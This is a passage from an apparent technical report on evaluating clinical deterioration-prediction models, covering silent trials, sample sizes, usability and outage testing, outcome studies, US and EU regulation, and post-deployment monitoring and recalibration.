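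The Kaiser rules use symptoms and signs in the notes to label events, so if nobody wrote down a patient's breathlessness, the rules record no event and the model's failure to predict it isn't counted. Sensitivity might then look the same in patients with thin notes as in everyone else, even if the model misses more of their events. The remedy is for clinicians to review the full records of a sample of these patients, including drug charts and X-rays, to find events that the rules missed.

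These comparisons need more events than most hospitals expect. If 100 events are divided equally among four groups, each group has 25. If the model catches 15 of the 25 in the group with the least text, its sensitivity for that group is 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Some patients get no usable score, and a validation study may leave them out. Epic advises against relying on the second version of its sepsis model in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model had a sensitivity of 60% in the other 70%, so it flagged only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance. Many of the excluded patients were probably septic on arrival, when no forecast could have helped,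 but the hospital still needs another way to find them.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the staff treating them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, note that this design is also called silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation. They consider the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety a major gap in the field. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a September 2026 review, places this step after external validation and before any study in which clinicians see the predictions.

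Live data differ from a research extract in ways that are hard to foresee. Extracts contain signed notes, corrected laboratory values and diagnosis codes that staff added after discharge. A live model gets unsigned draft notes or no notes, preliminary results and a problem list that nobody has updated. A software upgrade may rename a field, so the model stops receiving potassium values and fills in an average.

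Researchers have published few silent trials. One of the studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed tested a model for hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidney) in children, and its performance fell sharply in the first silent trial despite good earlier results. They also cite a 2026 review of silent trials that found no formal guidance on how to run them and wide variation in how researchers report them. Most of the direct evidence on live systems comes from radiology in rich countries, so we can learn little from it about software that reads notes.

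#### How long to run it

The length depends on the number of events, and a simple formula gives a first estimate. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the trial needs:

events = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 62

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at a London children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions in six months, or about 175 a month. If an adult heart service admitted patients at that rate and 4.9% of them deteriorated, as in Kotula and colleagues' study, it would see about 8.6 deteriorations a month.

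| Length of trial | Admissions | Events | Margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 526 | 26 | ±15 points |
| 7 months | 1,265 | 62 | ±10 points |
| 29 months | 5,020 | 246 | ±5 points |

A seven-month trial looks reasonable for this service. Small trials can easily mislead. For example, in a trial with ten events, a model that catches only 74% of events in the long run would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

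Testing takes longer for ventricular arrhythmia because a large hospital with three dozen cases a year would need about 21 months to reach 62 events. Several hospitals may have to pool their results. In the meantime, a short silent trial can check whether live scores match those calculated from the research extract, which requires no events. The hospital stores each live score, then recalculates it from the extract a month later, using the same index time. If the two scores differ for many patients, the validation results do not apply to the live system.

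Alerts also accumulate quickly. The model in the first 1,000-patient example alerted for 13.5% of patients, so a service with 175 admissions a month would collect about 71 alerts in three months, enough to estimate a PPV of 30% to within 11 percentage points.

#### What to record

For predictive models, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring calibration, net benefit, alert frequency and results in subgroups, as well as the usual accuracy figures. The AF review adds delays, missing data and how often the model meets patients of a kind it was not built for. A model that reads notes should also store, with every score:

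- the exact text and values it received, and when they arrived
- the version of the model and of any prompt
- the time at which staff first acted on the problem, such as an order for intravenous furosemide
- whether an AI scribe drafted the notes.

The third item shows how many correct alerts would have come too late to help. A model that catches 80% of events but alerts after the furosemide order in half of those cases would give useful warning of only 40% of events.

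Keeping the output hidden matters because alerts can change the outcome they predict. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model after hospitals had switched it on. An alert could lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the sepsis definition, and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates, which makes a large effect less likely. For heart failure, the bias could go either way. An alert that prompts two intravenous doses helps meet the Kaiser rules for an event, while one that prompts an early change of tablets may prevent an event and look like a false alarm.

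A silent trial also raises an ethical problem, since the model may flag a patient who is about to collapse while nobody on the ward can see the alert. Telephoning the ward about the worst cases would help those patients if the alerts were right, but it would end the silent trial for them. The hospital has to decide in advance whether to make these calls. The case for staying silent is strongest when nobody yet knows whether the alerts are reliable and staff continue all their usual checks.

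The results of a hidden run should inform decisions about the system. In an English lung cancer project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used the hidden run to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case, which sets out the hazards and how the hospital controls them.

### Usability tests and outages

A model can pass every earlier test and still lead staff to worse decisions. Before it starts sending alerts, the nurses and doctors who will receive them should work through simulated patients, some with the model's predicted risk on screen and some without. A few of the displayed risks should be deliberately wrong. If a patient has gained three kilograms and can't lie flat but the screen shows a 2% risk, a nurse who moves on to the next patient is trusting the model too much. El Arab and colleagues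 describe a study of brain scans in which a language model improved doctors' average performance but also led them to change some correct answers to wrong ones.

The test should measure whether staff make the right decision more often with the alert than without it, counted separately for correct and incorrect alerts. Agreement between staff and the model is not a good measure of success. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that high agreement can mean either appropriate trust or overreliance. Observers should also time the work. If checking one alert takes 15 minutes because the nurse has to search for the note that triggered it, nine alerts a day on a 30-bed ward will take more than two hours.

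Models can also stop working. One of the live systems that El Arab and colleagues reviewed sometimes failed to receive the images it needed, and its technical failures made extra work for staff. If a model uses both notes and vital signs and the notes stop arriving, it may go on producing plausible risk estimates from the vital signs alone.

The screen should show "no current score" when an input is missing or too old, and should never show the last score without its time. Someone has to receive fault messages at any hour and know whom to call. The ward also needs a fallback that works without the model, such as an early warning score that nurses can add up from vital signs. When service returns, the software should score each patient afresh and discard any alerts held up by the outage. Otherwise, after a six-hour outage, 20 wards that each get nine alerts a day would receive a total of about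 45 old alerts at once.

The hospital can test its monitoring during the silent trial by stopping the flow of notes to the model for an hour without warning the team responsible. If nobody notices by the next morning, the model isn't ready to alert staff.

### TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI

Two reporting guidelines cover most of these checks. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers using it should describe where the patients came from, how they defined the outcome and when they measured it, how they chose the sample size, and how they handled missing data. They should also report both calibration and ranking, explain any class balancing, describe what they did about fairness between groups, and state whether others can obtain the data and code. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their sepsis study.

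DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. Its checklist includes the system's intended use, the training users received, how the system fitted into their work, how often they followed or rejected its advice, and any errors, harms or software changes during the study. Hospitals can also use the checklist to plan usability tests, although tests with simulated patients come before the studies it was written for. Legal duties and trials of live alerts are separate matters.

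A study can meet either guideline and still report a useless model, because both cover what to disclose but set no minimum performance. Most other frameworks are no stricter. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, by López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, reviewed 46 of them up to February 2026. Only 15.9% included clinical measures such as predictive values or calibration, and only 11.4% called for validation that matched the intended use, with independent outside data and attention to how researchers had selected the patients. The hospital therefore has to decide whether to stop, using the numbers it wrote down at the start.

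## Patient outcomes, regulation and monitoring

A model can pass all these tests without helping patients, because an accurate alert is no use if the team already knows about the patient or has no effective treatment to offer. Only studies in which staff act on live alerts can show whether patients do better. Most such studies test models of general deterioration that use vital signs and other structured data.

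### Deaths before and after alerts in 11 hospitals

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,132 high-risk patients in the RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals had connected the Epic Deterioration Index, a score based on structured data, to their rapid response teams (critical care staff who come to the ward when a patient gets worse). The share of high-risk patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

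*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates each patient's EDI score every 15 minutes and messages the rapid response team's phones when the score passes 60. It sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The teams saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

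The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for differences between the patients and by 18% after it. The adjusted fall would take mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%. That is 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, a surprisingly large effect for 12 extra team visits. If the extra visits alone caused the fall, more than one in four of them saved a life. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may also have helped. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic messages.

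A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes from each other or from other changes at the same time, such as in staffing or the mix of infections. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that simultaneous events may strongly confound such studies. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences.

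The group of patients classed as "high-risk" could also have changed. The score uses nursing assessments, so if training led nurses to record more, it might have pushed more patients past 60. Suppose 1,000 patients qualified before the training and 231 died. If better recording added 200 milder cases with a mortality of 10%, the rate would drop to 20.9% even if no lives were saved. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid this problem.

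### Patients on either side of the threshold

A regression discontinuity study compares patients just above and just below a threshold. If a hospital sets its alert at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 61 set it off. A sudden drop in bad outcomes at 60 is then probably due to the alert, since illness does not change abruptly at that point.

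*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design to study the same Epic index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The alert programme was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it applies mainly to patients near the threshold. The outcome is also hard to interpret because it includes decisions by staff. In New Jersey, staff made more rapid response calls to help patients, while *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* counts a call as a bad outcome. Both can make sense, since early treatment may prevent a later emergency. But a fall in calls alone can't show that patients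 did better, so studies should report deaths and cardiac arrests separately.

### Randomised trials

Randomised trials have given mixed results. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes Bailey and colleagues' trial of alerts, which covered 19,116 patients at one US hospital between 2007 and 2011. The alerts were good at identifying patients who later died or went to intensive care, but sending the alerts to a nurse manager changed neither outcome.

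Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a display of each patient's risk over time, based partly on continuous heart and breathing signals. Staff could see the display for some beds but not others. The main outcome did not differ between the groups. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients into them. The analysis dropped patients when they were transferred, which weakened the randomisation.

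The best result comes from CONCERN, a system that uses what nurses record to infer how worried they are. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 units in four US hospitals. In half of the units, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, which was updated hourly. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems and included 60,893 hospital stays.

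| First event in the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

A hazard ratio of 0.64 means that the event occurred at 64% of the usual-care rate at any given time. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% compared with 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter. The paper reports an 11.2% reduction, but its averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours give 8.6%.

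Two features of the analysis may exaggerate the effect on deaths. The first is that the table counts a death only if no other listed event came before it, so a patient who went to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. The hazard ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected in the icon group and about 100 more transfers. If a quarter of those extra transfers later died, the apparent benefit would shrink by a quarter but still be large.

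The other question concerns patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. The researchers excluded patients who received such an order before any of the outcomes. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss a dying patient's wishes, that patient could receive an order and be excluded, while a similar patient in the other group stayed in the analysis. A count of all deaths, including those of excluded patients, would settle both questions.

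CONCERN is the closest of these systems to a model that reads notes. Its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes combining machine learning with language processing. But much of the signal comes from when and how often nurses record something. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the ward requires checks every six. Another nurse might withhold metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90.

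The purpose of a model like this is to detect what a clinician already suspects, although Kamran and colleagues treated this as a flaw in a sepsis predictor. The nurse gains little from the icon, but a doctor who has not spoken to her may learn a lot from it.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that warned physicians when a hospital patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and it met its primary outcome. The software predicted death from any cause rather than a particular arrhythmia.

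### Cardiac arrest alerts in South Korea

Three South Korean hospitals introduced a model that uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest on general wards. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions to these hospitals, which started using the model at different times. After adjustment, its introduction was associated with 21% fewer arrests on the wards and 15% fewer deaths. The staggered start dates make it easier to separate the effect of the alerts from a general trend, but the dates were not randomised.

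*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a larger effect from a much weaker design. Of 2,906 patients with alerts, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of those patients and 2.07% of the others.

Those percentages represent about 15 and 31 arrests. A patient who arrested an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would be counted in the second group. Such patients make the response look protective even if it does nothing, because patients in the first group had to avoid an arrest until someone responded. A few early arrests could account for much of the difference.

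*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the protocol for a better test, a stepped-wedge trial in which groups of patients switch from usual care to the alerts in a random order. The groups that have not yet switched serve as the comparison over the same months.

### Missing evidence for notes, heart failure and arrhythmia

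None of these studies tested a model that reads notes to predict worsening heart failure or arrhythmia. They make it plausible that alerts from such a model could help. However, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, finds limited and inconsistent evidence that early warning scores improve outcomes that matter to patients.

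Recent text may also be missing when a model makes a prediction. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* used stored messages between hospital staff from 2018 to 2021. In 54% of the 5,114 hospital stays in which the patient deteriorated, staff had sent no new messages about the patient in the preceding six hours.

A trial for heart failure would have to be large. If 5% of patients have a worsening event within 30 days and the alerts reduce that to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if it randomises whole wards. The heart service in the silent-trial example, with 175 admissions a month, would need more than six years to enrol that many, so several hospitals would have to take part.

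### When US law treats the software as a device

A hospital or developer also has to find out whether the model is legally a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern, such as an ECG waveform.
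2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations to consider, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Clinical notes fit the second condition well. The source of a fact can matter more than its content. For example, a doctor's written comment that an ECG shows AF is medical information, but software that finds AF in the tracing is a device. A single blood pressure reading is also medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen measurements form a pattern, so many models that combine notes with frequent vital signs fail the first condition.

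Time-critical alerts usually fail the fourth. The FDA's reasoning is that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to check them. It gives several examples close to this subject:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
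| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily heart rate, oxygen level, blood pressure or similar data | Device |
| Uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to alert staff to deterioration | Device |
| Detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sends an alert | Device |

The twice-daily list described earlier, of patients at risk of worsening heart failure within 48 hours, would almost certainly count as a medical device. A two-year AF risk score based on discharge reports is more likely to avoid device requirements, because a doctor can take a week to consider the result.

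Even then, the doctor must be able to see what the score is based on. The FDA describes software that reads a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The task is not time-critical, but the FDA counts the software as a device, partly because the doctor can't see which information it used or which variables mattered most. A note embedding of 768 numbers would have the same problem, while a short list of extracted facts, such as left atrial size and loop diuretic use, would be easier to check.

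The boundary is still unclear in places. According to National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, but kept it in at least one place. This matters little for urgent alerts, which still fail the fourth condition. The guidance is also non-binding, so a developer with a borderline product should ask the FDA before selling it.

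### The EU's two sets of rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can avoid some of these steps under strict conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

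The AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, so most deterioration alerts would qualify. The duties have been postponed to 2 August 2028 for these devices and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. A ward alert would normally have the later date, but a tool that ranks patients on arrival at an emergency department might have the earlier one. The postponements do not affect the medical device rules, which already apply.

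### A monitoring plan

Approval before sale can't show whether the model still works at a hospital a year later. Before the model goes live, the hospital should agree what it will measure, how often, and which results will lead it to pause the alerts. The table gives example limits for the 30-bed ward, which expects nine alerts a day, about one in eight of which will be true.

| Measure | How often | Limit |
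|---|---|---|
| Missing notes, values or scores | Every hour, automatically | Any failure that lasts more than an hour |
| Alert volume | Weekly | Fewer than 40 or more than 90, against 63 expected |
| PPV | Monthly | Below 8%, against 12.5% expected |
| Calibration | Every three months | More than 1.5 times as many events predicted as observed, or the reverse |
| Sensitivity and calibration in subgroups | Yearly | A large gap that remains after review of individual cases |
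| Events without an alert | Monthly | Several misses with the same cause |

The monitoring intervals depend on how quickly data accumulate. There are about 270 alerts a month, enough to estimate a PPV of 12.5% to within about four percentage points if the alerts were independent. Many are repeats, so the estimate is somewhat less precise. Only about 30 patients deteriorate in three months, so chance alone can shift the ratio of predicted to observed events by a factor of about 1.4. Subgroup estimates need a year of data, probably from several wards.

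Alert volume is the fastest signal to monitor because it can be measured without waiting for patient outcomes. It also changes when alert settings change. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a live deterioration model that updates its prediction every 20 minutes and, after each alert, blocks further alerts about that patient for six hours. If a software update removed that rule, the number of alerts could quickly multiply even though the predictions stayed the same.

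A model that reads notes needs some extra checks. The hospital can track the average note length, the delay before notes reach the model, the share that AI scribes drafted and how often common terms such as "orthopnoea" appear. A sudden change in any of these is a warning of drift, the loss of accuracy that follows changes in patients, practice or documentation. CONCERN includes a similar check, in which software compares the amount of data for each variable with past amounts and emails the team if something looks wrong.

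Using a model can also change what staff write. Rossetti and colleagues worried that nurses would alter their charting once an algorithm was using it, so their original plan allowed for a new version of the algorithm every three months. They report that a check at the first health system found no need for one, and the same version ran throughout the trial. A hospital can't assume that its staff will behave the same way, especially if they learn that one phrase turns the icon red.

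Staff should pause the alerts at once for some problems, such as notes attached to the wrong patient or a failed input that the model replaces with an average. For others, such as a month of poor performance, they should investigate before pausing the alerts, because the change may be due to chance. Someone with the authority to switch the alerts off should be on duty at all hours. Before restarting the alerts, the team should identify the cause and run the repaired model without showing its output to clinicians until its scores match those expected from the records.

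### The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, uses a model called MUST-Plus to estimate whether a patient is malnourished from structured data such as body mass index and blood tests. The hospitals refer high-risk patients to dietitians. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) compared the model's predictions with dietitians' assessments and found that it was poorly calibrated. They fitted a correction using data from 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022, then tested it on 17,278 patients from 2023.

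The malnutrition model ranked patients well, with a C-index of 0.81, but the risks it predicted were far too high. The calibration intercept was −1.17, so the actual odds of malnutrition were about a third of the predicted odds. The error was larger for women (−1.49) than for men (−0.88). Calibration also differed between Black and white patients, although the model ranked patients about equally well within each group.

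Liou and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed since the model was developed. Training on balanced classes could also explain the calibration intercept of −1.17 that they found. There were 3.2 patients without malnutrition for each patient with it, so balancing the classes would multiply the predicted odds by 3.2, which alone would produce that intercept. The match could be a coincidence, but the model may have been miscalibrated from the start. A hospital can distinguish this from later drift if it measures calibration at launch.

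Recalibration brought the overall intercept close to zero and greatly reduced the gap between women and men. It also changed who got flagged. These figures are per 1,000 patients, 232 of them malnourished:

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Malnourished patients flagged | 174 | 81 |
| Other patients flagged | 200 | 54 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 35% |
| PPV | 47% | 60% |

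The recalibrated model missed 93 more malnourished patients per 1,000, and its sensitivity for women was only 27%. This probably happened because the predicted risks fell while the alert threshold stayed the same. If the threshold was 50%, for example, a new one of roughly 25% would flag about the same patients as before. Liou and colleagues also expect a lower threshold to restore sensitivity. A hospital that recalibrates a model already in use should therefore reset the threshold the same day. Otherwise, it may lose half of the useful alerts even though every calibration measure improves.

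### When successful treatment makes a model look wrong

Monitoring gets harder if the alerts work. In the first 1,000-patient example, the model sends 135 alerts for worsening heart failure, and 40 are followed by an event. If staff responded to every alert and prevented half of those events, only 20 of the 135 alerts would be followed by an event.

| | Staff don't see the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
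|---|---|---|
| Events | 50 | 30 |
| Alerts followed by an event | 40 | 20 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model has not changed and 20 patients have avoided an event, but both measures are worse. A team that looked only at the monitoring table might switch the model off.

Recalibration could cause the same harm less noticeably. Patients with alerts now have an observed event rate of 15%, so recalibration would halve their predicted risk. With an alert threshold of 20%, many of them would no longer trigger alerts or get early treatment. Their event rate would then rise, and the next recalibration would raise their predicted risk again.

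The most reliable remedy is to keep a comparison group whose alerts staff don't see. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study in which software sent deterioration alerts to some units and suppressed them in others. Patients in the units with alerts were more likely to get drugs to support the heart and less likely to die within 30 days. Patients in the other units still got urgent help if they met the usual criteria. The study did not assign patients at random, but a hospital could do so.

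A hospital would need about 120 flagged patients with visible alerts and 120 with hidden alerts to detect a fall in events from 30% to 15%. At 135 alerts per 1,000 patients, the heart service with 175 admissions a month would take about ten months to reach that total. Introducing the model ward by ward in random order provides this comparison and still gives every ward the alerts eventually.

Once every ward has the model, the hospital can compare patients just above and below the alert threshold. It can also check calibration among patients well below the threshold, whose care the alerts should hardly affect. If 3% of patients with a predicted risk of 3% have an event, but patients with a predicted risk of 30% have half as many events as expected, treatment prompted by the alerts is a likely explanation. If both groups have half as many events as expected, drift is more likely. The check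 is imperfect because other changes, such as a new heart failure drug, might also mainly help the sickest patients.

Staff can also record what they find when they answer an alert. If a nurse finds that a patient has gained two kilograms and can't lie flat, the alert was useful, even if a higher diuretic dose then prevents the predicted event and the alert is counted as a false alarm. But the nurse may look harder for fluid because of the alert. To check for this, a second clinician who doesn't know which patients were flagged could examine a sample of patients at the same time, including some the model did not flag.
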